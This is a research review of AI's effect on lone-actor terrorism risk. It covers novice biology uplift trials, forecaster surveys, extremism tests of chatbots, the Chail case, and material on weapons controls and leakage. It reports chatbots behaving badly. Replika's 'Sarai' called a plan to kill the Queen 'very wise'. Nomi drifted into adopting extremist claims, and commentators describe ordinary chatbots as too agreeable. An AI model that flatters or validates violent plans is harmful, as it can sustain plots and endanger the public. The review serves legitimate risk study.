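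Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The 41 percent may also be too high, because people who planned well may have been more careful at the bench too. But the analysis suggests that the trial's result may not hold for long, because newer models may avoid these mistakes even though they won't make novices less clumsy. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions much better.

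Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers being inexperienced. The trial partly supports their argument. Many novices learned one core skill without a teacher, but more than nine in ten failed to put all three together.

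### Tasks on a screen or on paper

AI has made a larger relative difference in tasks that involve no physical work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without biology training difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so newer models don't explain the larger effect.

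The choice of measure explains part of the difference. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts average accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, a gain of 12 percentage points. (The ratio of these rounded averages is 3.4, so the published figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks.) In cell culture, AI raised the success rate by a similar 13.5 points, from 55.3 to 68.8 percent, but the ratio was only about 1.2 because so many people succeeded without AI.

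Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time, so this does not show that AI turns a novice into an expert. The design was also looser than Active Site's in that ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and only the other 47 were assigned to one condition.

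Zhang and colleagues also ran the models alone, the third test that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. On these tasks, unlike in laboratory work, a user could do well by passing on the model's answer unchanged, but many participants apparently lost marks by doing something else.

RAND and OpenAI each published an earlier study of written work in 2024. Chan and colleagues report that neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI over using the internet. Both tested models that are now several generations old, so the studies are mainly useful as a starting point for the trend.

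A much larger study tested planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional attackers. One group used only a search engine, another used an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Each plan then received four to six assessments from specialists who did not know whether its writer had used AI.

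Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. The model met this standard in one of the four fields. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a repeat of the test showed no material uplift in any field. Because the standard is strict, the model may still have helped in the other three fields without meeting it.

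In all four fields, specialists rated enough of the model's instruction as expert-level to exceed the study's threshold. But the model did not meet the standard for uplift in every field, which suggests that expert-level instruction is not enough to produce uplift. Judging the quality of the text alone would therefore have been misleading. Nobody carried out a plan, so the specialists' estimates of whether one would work were informed guesses.

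### Novices or trained people

The studies define novices differently. Active Site accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Zhang and colleagues included people who had studied English or philosophy, along with programmers. For three of their four fields, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course but excluded people who had finished a degree in the subject. These groups might have gained different amounts from AI help even if they had used identical models.

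Some critics of the Active Site trial think that novices are the wrong people to test. They argue that trained people start much closer to success, so AI would make them dangerous before a trial detected a large benefit for novices. The need to succeed at every stage supports this argument, because help with one stage produces more successes among people who can already manage the others.

But there are far more novices than trained biologists, and specialists disagreed widely about what novices could do. In an article for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Righetti, a senior author on the trial, argues that the trial's baseline is one of its main contributions. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although these will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and research with dangerous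 uses needs closer oversight.

Some evidence suggests that people with training gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study, AI raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may be especially useful to an expert in a neighbouring field, who understands the methods but lacks specific knowledge. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more from AI at cell culture. All their participants had little experience, so the trial provides little evidence about people with real training.

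The clearest result for experts comes from a trial Anthropic ran in 2026 while assessing its Claude Mythos Preview model. PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for a demanding virology task. Those with the model earned an average of 64 percent of the available marks, compared with 37 percent for those with only the internet, a relative gain of about 70 percent.

*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment, reports that the plans still had an average of 4.3 critical failures each with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, which suggests that differences of about one failure may be due to chance in groups this small.

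It is hard to judge danger from a partial score, because one critical failure may be enough to stop an attempt. If failures occurred independently and at random, about one plan in 740 would have none when the average was 6.6 per plan, and about one in 74 when the average was 4.3. Reducing failures by a third would therefore make a flawless plan ten times as likely, though still rare. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and a plan with no faults on paper would still have to work in the laboratory. But the example shows that a trial in which everybody fails can miss a large change in the chance of success.

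In September 2026, Anthropic assessed a newer model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training but could not replace rare experts. If this is right, the people to worry about most have skills somewhere between those of Active Site's undergraduates and Anthropic's biologists. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested people at this level.

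### What forecasters expected, and what they did with the answer

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12 percent of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it.

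Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8 percent success without AI and 16 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although 17 people are too few to be sure. But they may have had the best idea of how much AI would add, because their forecasts imply that it would multiply success by about 1.3, very close to the later pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling.

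Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median for these 65 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

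The researchers then asked people to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models had different results. The median estimate was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the AI group and only 5 percent of the other group finished. It was 0.3 percent if only 5 percent of the participants finished, and 1.3 percent if half did. These answers roughly fit a fixed risk of 0.2 percent plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who succeed.

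On that rule, only about a third of the original 0.3 percent depends on what novices can do. The rest would come from accidents, states, trained people and other sources the trial did not cover. That is why a fivefold increase in novices' success would only roughly double the forecasters' estimate of the risk. Their reasoning resembles the stage model, in which laboratory skill is one of several obstacles.

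These figures are opinions, however, and they varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. The trial moved the median by a third. It could narrow the disagreement about what novices can do, but most of the disagreement about the risk must be about things no laboratory trial measures, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

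### From volunteers to attackers

The volunteers had several advantages over a lone attacker. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, with the right materials somewhere in its inventory, and gave everyone safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. They had no neighbours to deceive and no reason to fear arrest. They did not have to link the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Success rates of 5 to 7 percent under these conditions suggest that very few novices would manage something similar alone, at least with the tools of 2025.

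In other ways, the trial was harder than real life. Participants had 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, while a determined person could spend evenings and weekends on a project for a year. Someone who relied on AI for that long might also learn to use it better than the volunteers did. Righetti thinks trials may underestimate models for this reason, and because outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

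These differences affect the success rates of both groups, so they may not change the uplift. The trial cannot show whether AI would help more in a poorly equipped setting, where a person has to improvise, or less, because nobody gets far enough to benefit.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. The participants began with models from the first half of 2025 and got GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about repeating the trial, and the median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. But the forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures began with bad advice. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate near-term progress on AI benchmarks.

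Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with a model from late 2026. Developers have released many new results, but mostly from tests of the model alone. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes three tests from OpenAI's assessment of its latest models: predicting the outcomes of unpublished experiments, developing new computational methods, and carrying out laboratory work in a simulation. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a set of 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. Progress on such tasks could remove some of the errors that held the Active Site participants back, but it cannot show how many more novices would finish.

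Trials are too slow to keep up with new models. Righetti reports that the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies launched four new frontier models during it. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. Righetti therefore proposes separate trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. That would work for models that a company can restrict later, as he acknowledges, but not for releases that nobody can take back, such as open-weight models.

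One recent pilot suggests that trial results can go out of date quickly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold gain in speed. But this was a software task, on which a model can do much of the work itself, so the gain for a novice in a laboratory could be much smaller.

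## Persistence: staying motivated alone

Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour and set their timetable. A lone plotter has to stay motivated by himself, often for months, with few people he can safely talk to about his plans. The evidence on whether AI would help him comes from case records and from tests in which researchers pose as extremists and score the chatbots' replies.

### The loop between motivation and capability

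Schuurman and colleagues built their study of 55 lone actors around a feedback loop between motivation and capability. Motivation drives a person to look for the means to attack, such as a weapon or training, and believing he is capable keeps him motivated. Interrupting either half of the loop can therefore end a plot. For example, a plotter who can't get a weapon may lose interest and stop looking for one.

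In this account, a person's motivation changes with his circumstances, and the grievance that first made him think of violence may not be what keeps him going a year later. In 44 percent of the cases, an identifiable trigger came before the planning, so believing that violence is justified is probably not enough by itself to start a plot.

The researchers started from this loop and did not test it, but they did find that, on average, people began to gather the means for an attack before they chose a target. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that some lone actors fit their intentions to what they can already do, which would make a sense of capability even more important. But some of this early "preparation" was probably ordinary gun ownership, since only 47 percent of the lone actors who had firearms got them specifically for an attack.

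A person's belief in his own ability can keep him going even if it is wrong. A chatbot that praised a hopeless plan could keep a plotter motivated without teaching him anything, while an accurate one might discourage him by showing how much he could not do. In the Active Site trial, people with AI grew less confident in its help as the weeks passed. We therefore cannot infer from a trial's results on skill whether AI makes people more persistent.

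### The moral barrier

Ideology, authority figures and watching a lot of extreme violence can all weaken a person's resistance to killing. Research that Schuurman and colleagues cite suggests that this resistance is harder to overcome alone than in a group, where members can hear others call violence acceptable and effective.

Most of the 55 had some support of this kind. Sixty-two percent had contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists, a third mixed with leaders in those circles, and 31 percent had belonged to a radical group. Other people mostly gave them permission to attack, and pressed or directed them to do it in only two cases. Nearly half of the 55 had also been violent before, so their resistance to violence may already have been lower.

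### How long plots last

People with closer ties to a movement seem to keep going for longer. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) compared 33 of the same 55 people. It classed 23 as "Autonomous", meaning they fit into a radical movement but chose to attack alone. The other ten, classed as "Volatile", were impulsive, often had criminal records, and stayed on the edge of radical groups whose members found them unreliable.

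| | Autonomous (23) | Volatile (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with radical leaders | 61% | 10% |
| Membership of a radical group | 57% | 30% |
| Help with planning | 26% | 0% |
| Intent formed (average months before attack or arrest) | 30 | 16 |
| Planning began (months before) | 10 | 4 |
| Preparation began (months before) | 48 | 4 |

Autonomous attackers held on to their intention for about twice as long. Lindekilde and colleagues had expected this difference because a movement that endorses violence can keep reassuring a member that violence is justified. They see lone-actor radicalisation as a variation on group radicalisation. Autonomous attackers' preparation seems to start before their intention, perhaps because many were Americans who already owned guns.

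But the steadiness that lets someone stick to a plan for years may also help him keep his place in a group. If so, social ties are partly a sign of persistence, not only a cause of it. The attackers also differed in ideology. Nine of the ten Volatile attackers were Islamists, while most of the Autonomous ones were right-wing or anti-abortion extremists. Lindekilde and colleagues call their study exploratory and report no significance tests.

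Even among the ten Volatile attackers, none attacked spontaneously, and nine had at least a rudimentary plan. The article's text describes them as more likely than Autonomous attackers to start planning after a trigger event, but its figures are 40 percent for Volatile attackers and 57 percent for Autonomous attackers.

Autonomous attackers killed an average of 10.3 people and Volatile ones 2, but this is weak evidence that persistence makes attacks much deadlier, because the Autonomous group includes Timothy McVeigh, whose 1995 bombing in Oklahoma City killed 168. If the average covers the 18 Autonomous people who attacked or tried to, the other 17 killed about one person each.

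### The people who gave up

All these figures describe people who attacked or whom the police arrested late in their preparations. They show how long these people kept going, but not how many others formed the same intention and gave it up without leaving a record.

The share of plotters who give up is therefore unknown. Schuurman and colleagues point out that far more people threaten violence than carry it out. This is consistent with a high dropout rate, but many of the people who make threats may never have meant them. Righetti's dropout estimates are reasonable guesses, but he had no count of abandoned plots to check them against.

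### What a companion could change

A movement gives its members company, reassurance that violence is justified, and confidence that the plan will work. A chatbot available at any hour could replace some of this. It would not turn a user away for being erratic, so it might matter most to people whom groups reject. It could also weaken a user's motivation to attack, because company from any source may relieve the loneliness behind some plots, and a chatbot can disagree with its user.

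Even a moderate effect would add up over time. On Righetti's estimates for biological plots, 32 percent of people who put in a month's work would last three months. Half of those would drop out by six months and half of the rest by a year, leaving 8 percent. If a companion made no difference in the first three months but then cut both dropout rates from a half to a quarter, about 18 percent would last a year, more than twice as many. If it instead raised both rates to three quarters, only 2 percent would. Both effects are hypothetical, but one real case seems to involve some of each.

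### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and had told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the evidence in detail.

Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of Indian civilians. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. On 2 December he joined Replika, an app that provides AI companions, and created a companion he called Sarai. He already had an intention, a target and a weapon by then, so the chatbot can have affected only the last three weeks or so of the plot.

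*The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) puts Chail's exchange with Sarai in that time at about 5,000 messages, which would be more than 200 a day. On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still thought he was a good person. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. When he later wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, Sarai called this "very wise" and said it thought he could do it, according to messages that the prosecution read out in court and The Journal reported. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

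But on 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, he told police that he had remembered these words in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that Chail remembered them "and so he abandoned his plan". If that is right, the same chatbot helped both to sustain the plot and to end it. The finding depends largely on Chail's own account, and he had an obvious interest in saying he had changed his mind. The message he said had stopped him was also about his own life rather than the Queen's.

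Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence had treated Chail and thought he had been psychotic. The third, the prosecution's expert, described a lonely and naive young man who still knew he was talking to a machine. Despite this disagreement, the prosecution's expert and one of the treating psychiatrists both thought the chatbot might have encouraged him. Hilliard found that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas, and possibly as early as September, but had formed the plan before that. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital, with five more years on licence.

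It is hard to say what Chail would have done without the app. Since childhood he had experienced imaginary figures, three men and a woman, and he came to believe Sarai was the woman. He said these figures had also encouraged him.

The case also shows how abandoned plots go unrecorded. Because Chail gave himself up to an armed officer, a database might well list his plot as foiled. If he had changed his mind at home a week earlier, there would probably be no public record of it.

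### Tests of longer conversations

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism, tested whether chatbots' replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, describe conversations with ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject, analysts played a user who was curious, one who was already convinced and one who was thinking of acting. Two analysts held separate conversations of up to ten prompts for each combination of chatbot, subject and user, for a total of 180 conversations and about 1,800 responses. Both analysts scored the responses from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

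About half of the responses clearly challenged or redirected the user. Arya, a chatbot made by the far-right platform Gab, did worst, with 162 of its 180 responses scoring 4 or 5. The other nine chatbots gave 54 such responses, or about one in 30. Three companion chatbots (Character.ai, Nomi and Replika) gave 33 of those 54. Their average score was 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the general-purpose chatbots.

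Without Arya, the average rose from 1.6 at the first response to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations Nomi adopted extremist claims it had rejected at the start. Claude's did not rise. The chatbots were no more careful with a user who was thinking of acting (1.7) than with one who was only curious (1.8).

Dukić and colleagues report that none of the chatbots encouraged violence, although some responses did not challenge it. Even Arya argued for legal means. The most common fault in the high-risk responses was agreement with a conspiracy theory. For someone who already has a plan, such agreement would do more to weaken his moral barrier to violence than to make him feel capable.

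The scores may have risen over the ten prompts partly because the analysts wrote many of their own follow-up questions and pressed harder where a chatbot showed a weakness. Ten prompts is also a short conversation. Chail's was hundreds of times as long, and these results don't show whether the scores would have kept rising. The analysts also judged the text, not its effect on a reader, and Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such conversations with real-world action.

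They nevertheless present Chail as a model case, in which talking to a chatbot turned a private fantasy into a moral justification for killing. The court's chronology doesn't support this well, because Chail had decided to kill the Queen months before he downloaded the app.

### Hall's warning and its critics

Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, has warned about chatbots built by extremists. *AI chatbots posing risks of terrorism incitement* (Williams, 2024) reported that Hall had posed as an ordinary user and found a chatbot that readily glorified Islamic State. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), Hall considered seven kinds of terrorist harm that might come from generative AI, and wrote that the popularity of sex chatbots was a warning that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic".

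*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) found little evidence that they could. Hall's evidence was the popularity of sex chatbots, his own experiments and the Chail case. But people's romantic attachments to chatbots do not show that they would take up terrorism at a chatbot's urging. In Hall's experiments, someone had probably made the Islamic State chatbot as a joke, and Hall had made the Osama bin Laden chatbot himself. Nobody had designed Sarai, Chail's chatbot, to recruit terrorists.

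In December 2025, Allen knew of no other confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped to radicalise someone towards political violence, though one before the French courts looked similar. He pointed out that users would have to seek out a terrorist chatbot and keep talking to it. He still considered Hall's concern reasonable as a forecast, and Hall had not claimed that the threat already existed.

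Varga is more worried about ordinary chatbots. He argues that their training makes them too agreeable, that users become attached to them, and that each extreme remark that goes unchallenged makes the next one seem normal. Friends and relatives usually push back, which he thinks is part of why most people with radical views never act on them. Varga concedes that the recent cases he discusses, including the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, do not prove a single causal path. His firm makes software that monitors conversations with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

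The older records give some reason to doubt that chatbots will often create violent intentions. Lone actors found encouragement in movements, propaganda and earlier attackers long before they could use chatbots, and hundreds of millions of people now use them without hurting anyone. A companion chatbot seems more likely to prolong an intention that began elsewhere, as may have happened with Chail.

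### Talking people out of it

In the ISD tests, Claude often recognised where a conversation was heading and suggested that the user talk to someone he trusted. Dukić and colleagues think chatbots might help professionals who work with people at risk of extremism, if independent researchers evaluate the chatbots first. They also argue that refusing to talk, or closing an account, is a poor substitute, because the person can go elsewhere.

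There is some evidence that a chatbot's arguments can change minds, though that evidence concerns false beliefs rather than violent plans. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

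Companions may also help some people who are thinking of suicide, which matters here because some attackers, including Chail, expect or want to die. *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika. Three percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so these students might have recovered anyway.

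The people in the conspiracy study had agreed to take part and did not choose their chatbot. A plotter can leave a chatbot that argues with him for one that agrees, so chatbots will probably be best at dissuading people who still have doubts. Chail, who asked Sarai whether he was a good person and whether he was mad, may have been one of them.

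## Opportunity: weapons, targets and being noticed

Sarai could encourage Chail, but it could not have given him a weapon or let him into the castle grounds. There is no sign that any person read his messages to it before his arrest. AI may affect an attacker's chances of staying unnoticed much more than the other two parts of opportunity, getting weapons and reaching a target.

### Firearms and national differences

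Groups usually kill more people per attack than individuals do, but the United States is an exception. Easier access to firearms is one possible reason. In *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, Phillips (2015) argues mainly for another, which is that American counterterrorism is unusually good at stopping groups. For example, it monitors communications, and the FBI can follow an organisation across state lines. If he is right, lone attackers in the United States look deadly compared with American groups partly because counterterrorism makes those groups less deadly.

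Comparing lone attackers across countries is a better way to judge the effect of guns. In Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (2016), Phillips writes that lone attackers in the United States tend to kill more people than those elsewhere. He lists easier access to high-capacity weapons, imitation of earlier shootings and other cultural factors as possible reasons, and leaves the question to future research.

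Later work supports the idea that guns matter. UW Medicine's *Firearms are most lethal weapons in U.S. terrorist attacks* describes a study of 2,817 attacks in the United States and other high-income countries between 2002 and 2016. Fewer than 10 percent of the attacks involved firearms, but those attacks caused about 55 percent of the deaths. The average attack with a gun therefore killed at least 11 times as many people as the average attack without one. According to Lincoln Daily News, the share of attacks involving guns was highest in the United States, at 20 percent, followed by the Netherlands at 14 percent.

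Guns probably don't account for all of that elevenfold difference. Some attackers may choose guns because they want to kill, and many of the other attacks may have been aimed at property. But access to weapons very likely makes some difference, since most lone attackers can do little with the means they have.

### What legal controls achieve

Evaluations of gun laws mostly find fewer mass shootings, but they don't prove that the laws were the cause. Barnard, Wright-Kelly and Brooks-Russell (2025) cite a study that linked the 1994 US federal ban on assault weapons to fewer mass shootings. They also note that mass shootings account for less than 1 percent of American firearm deaths. With so few events, a handful more or fewer can change the result. Policing and other laws also changed during the same years.

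Australia is the most cited example abroad. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, the government banned several kinds of gun and bought back hundreds of thousands. Simon Chapman and colleagues reported in 2016 that Australia had 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years before the reform, and none in the nearly 20 years after it. But New Zealand, which did not adopt the same ban at the time, also had no shooting on that scale between 1997 and the Christchurch attack of 2019. Australia's strict laws also did not stop two gunmen from killing 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025.

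The evidence on explosive ingredients is thinner. The European Union has restricted sales of certain chemicals to the public since 2014, and since 2021 it has required sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The effect of these rules is hard to measure because someone who gives up after a shop refuses to serve him leaves no record, and a fall in bombings could have other causes, such as a preference for simpler attacks.

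Controls of this kind can stop a plotter if a seller refuses to sell him the item, or if the seller reports the sale and the report leads the police to him. An evaluation that counted only attacks would miss the effect of the report if the police later classed the case as a foiled plot and credited their own investigation.

### Why advice does not supply a controlled item

A licensed gun dealer checks the buyer's age, criminal record or permit, and talking to a chatbot improves none of these, just as a patient who knows exactly which medicine he needs still has to get a prescription. An AI agent that can shop online doesn't change this either, as long as the seller checks who will receive the goods.

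An adviser can do less for a plan that depends more on something controlled. In the invented six-stage example, a plotter had a 0.5 chance of getting access to the means. Perfect advice on every other subject would not change that chance, so half of all plotters would still fail at that stage.

This protection is incomplete because many simple attacks require nothing that the law controls. An adviser might steer a frustrated plotter towards one of these, making him more likely to attack, though perhaps with less harm than he first intended. Advice could also help people evade the controls. In December 2026, prosecutors wrote to AI companies asking them to block information on evading gun laws, among other things.

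Controls also depend on enforcement. In *The Southport Inquiry*, her April 2026 statement to Parliament, British Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said that the teenager who carried out the 2024 Southport attack had bypassed the safeguards that should have stopped him from buying dangerous weapons. The government has since banned some types of blade and proposed stricter rules for selling knives online and delivering them.

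Physical protection at a target limits attackers much as controls on weapons do. *Five Things About Protecting Against Mass Attacks* (2023), a research summary from the US justice department's National Institute of Justice, recommends distance, barriers and clear exits because these reduce casualties before the emergency services arrive. A chatbot might help someone learn about a place but cannot remove a wall or a guard, and the GAO investigators found that some of its information about real sites was wrong.

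### What other people know beforehand

*Leakage* occurs when a plotter reveals their intent or preparations to other people before an attack. The term came into use after a 2000 study of school violence, and researchers have since found leakage among lone-actor terrorists of every kind. Some researchers also count the expression of extreme beliefs as leakage, but this is much weaker evidence that an attack is coming.

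| Sample | What others knew or heard | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, 119 lone actors | Extremist ideology | 79% |
| Gill and colleagues, 119 lone actors | Specific intent to act | 64% |
| Gill and colleagues, 119 lone actors | Details of preparations | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues, 55 lone actors | Radical or extremist convictions | 86% |
| European database, 2000–2014 | Leakage of any kind | 46% |

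The figures from Gill and colleagues appear in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (2021). In their sample, the people who knew of the intent were relatives and friends. The lower European figure comes from RUSI (2016). The gap between 46 and 64 percent may reflect different definitions and sources more than different behaviour. If a news report doesn't mention a warning, a researcher cannot tell whether nobody heard one or no journalist asked.

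Leakage can also be overstated, because plotters who talked are overrepresented in the records. After an attack, friends may remember an old remark as a clear threat when it sounded like a joke at the time. Even so, these figures make it hard to believe that lone attackers typically prepare in complete secrecy. Schuurman and colleagues found that disclosures generally began months or even years before the attack, and often came before any other visible preparation.

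Who hears the warning varies. In the European data, friends and family received 45 percent of the leakage from religiously inspired attackers but 18 percent of that from right-wing attackers, who more often posted on extremist forums or their own social media pages. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* examined 31 American cases inspired by Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. The people in these cases tended to express support for violence publicly, in writing and online, but more often shared their intent and specific plans by speaking to people they believed were fellow sympathisers.

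The most useful warnings in those American cases therefore reached sympathisers, the people least likely to pass them on, unless the supposed sympathiser was an undercover agent. All 31 people in the study had been convicted, so it provides little evidence about anyone who died in an attack or whom the police never found.

### How plots come to light

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Most were meant to kill or injure people. Plotters carried out 18, and the authorities foiled 68. For each foiled plot, the paper identified who had found the first clue.

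| Source of the first clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 20 |
| Federal law enforcement | 20 |
| State and local police | 15 |
| Intelligence agencies | 13 |

Intelligence agencies probably found more than this, since some of their successes remain secret. The clues were often ordinary. Nearly one plot in five came to light while police were investigating another crime. In 24 cases, either a member of the public reported a specific plot or the plotter unknowingly tried to recruit an informant or undercover agent. Only one discovery began with a report that somebody seemed to be scouting a target, although police have given this behaviour a great deal of attention.

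Plots by individuals went ahead more often than plots by groups (10 of 35 cases compared with 8 of 51), as one would expect if fewer accomplices meant fewer people who could talk. But the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance, and the British figures on convicted attackers suggest the opposite. Strom and colleagues also left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. They point out that police give such attacks lower priority, so whether a plot is discovered depends partly on how hard anyone is looking.

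The public plays an even larger role in stopping plots when mass attacks of every kind are counted. Irving, writing for RAND, describes a study of 640 plots between 1995 and 2020 that endangered at least four people in a public place. More than half ended before anyone was hurt, two thirds of them because of a tip from the public. That share is probably higher than Strom and colleagues found because the 640 plots include non-ideological ones, such as school shootings, where classmates and relatives may see the signs and intelligence agencies have no reason to look.

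But Irving also cites research showing that people worried about a potential attacker are much more likely to talk to him themselves, or do nothing, than to report him. The number of people who know about a plot is therefore a poor guide to how likely the police are to hear of it.

### Warnings without an owner

In March 2022, more than two years before the attack, the Southport attacker went missing from home, and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone. The Southport Inquiry (2026) concluded that officers with even a roughly adequate understanding of his history would have arrested him. They would then probably have searched his home and found terrorist material and the ingredients for a poison. Instead, the officers attributed the episode to his mental health.

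In October 2019 he repeatedly took a knife to school, intending to use it. That December, aged 13, he returned to the same school with weapons to kill a particular pupil, could not reach him and attacked another. His next school referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, and Prevent closed the case each time. According to Mahmood, officials judged him unsuitable for more intensive help because he had no fixed ideology, contrary to the guidance at the time. They also looked at each referral separately when they should have considered the growing pattern.

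Sir Adrian Fulford, who chaired the inquiry, thought its most important finding was that no organisation took responsibility for the danger the attacker posed to others. Police considered their work done once they had passed a report to social services. Social services repeatedly moved the case to a less intensive service, which repeatedly closed it. None of the available arrangements quite fitted him, because one dealt mainly with convicted offenders, another with terrorism, and others with harm to the child himself. Important facts also got lost between organisations. When he changed schools in 2022, the old school sent his file, but nobody at the new one opened it until after the attack.

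His parents knew more than any agency. In the week before the attack, they had information that he was collecting weapons and still intended to attack someone. They kept silent because they feared the authorities would take him into care or custody. The Southport Inquiry found that if they had spoken, he would not have been free to carry out the attack.

An inquiry like this starts from the one boy who killed people, so it cannot show how many others had similar records and never killed anyone. Some of the early signs, such as an interest in school shootings, must be fairly common among troubled teenagers. But it is much rarer for a boy with a record of violence to be found with a knife and say he wanted to use it, and here the inquiry's judgement is convincing even without hindsight.

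The government has since tightened its rules on repeated referrals, and Counter Terrorism Policing has accepted that it contributed to the failure. Mahmood also promised a new offence of planning an attack without an ideological motive, which British law did not cover. The research summarised by the National Institute of Justice had recommended a simpler remedy in 2023, giving every case one lead responsible for following it up. A chatbot company that refers a user to the police adds one more report to this system, and better detection will achieve little if nobody is responsible for acting on that report.

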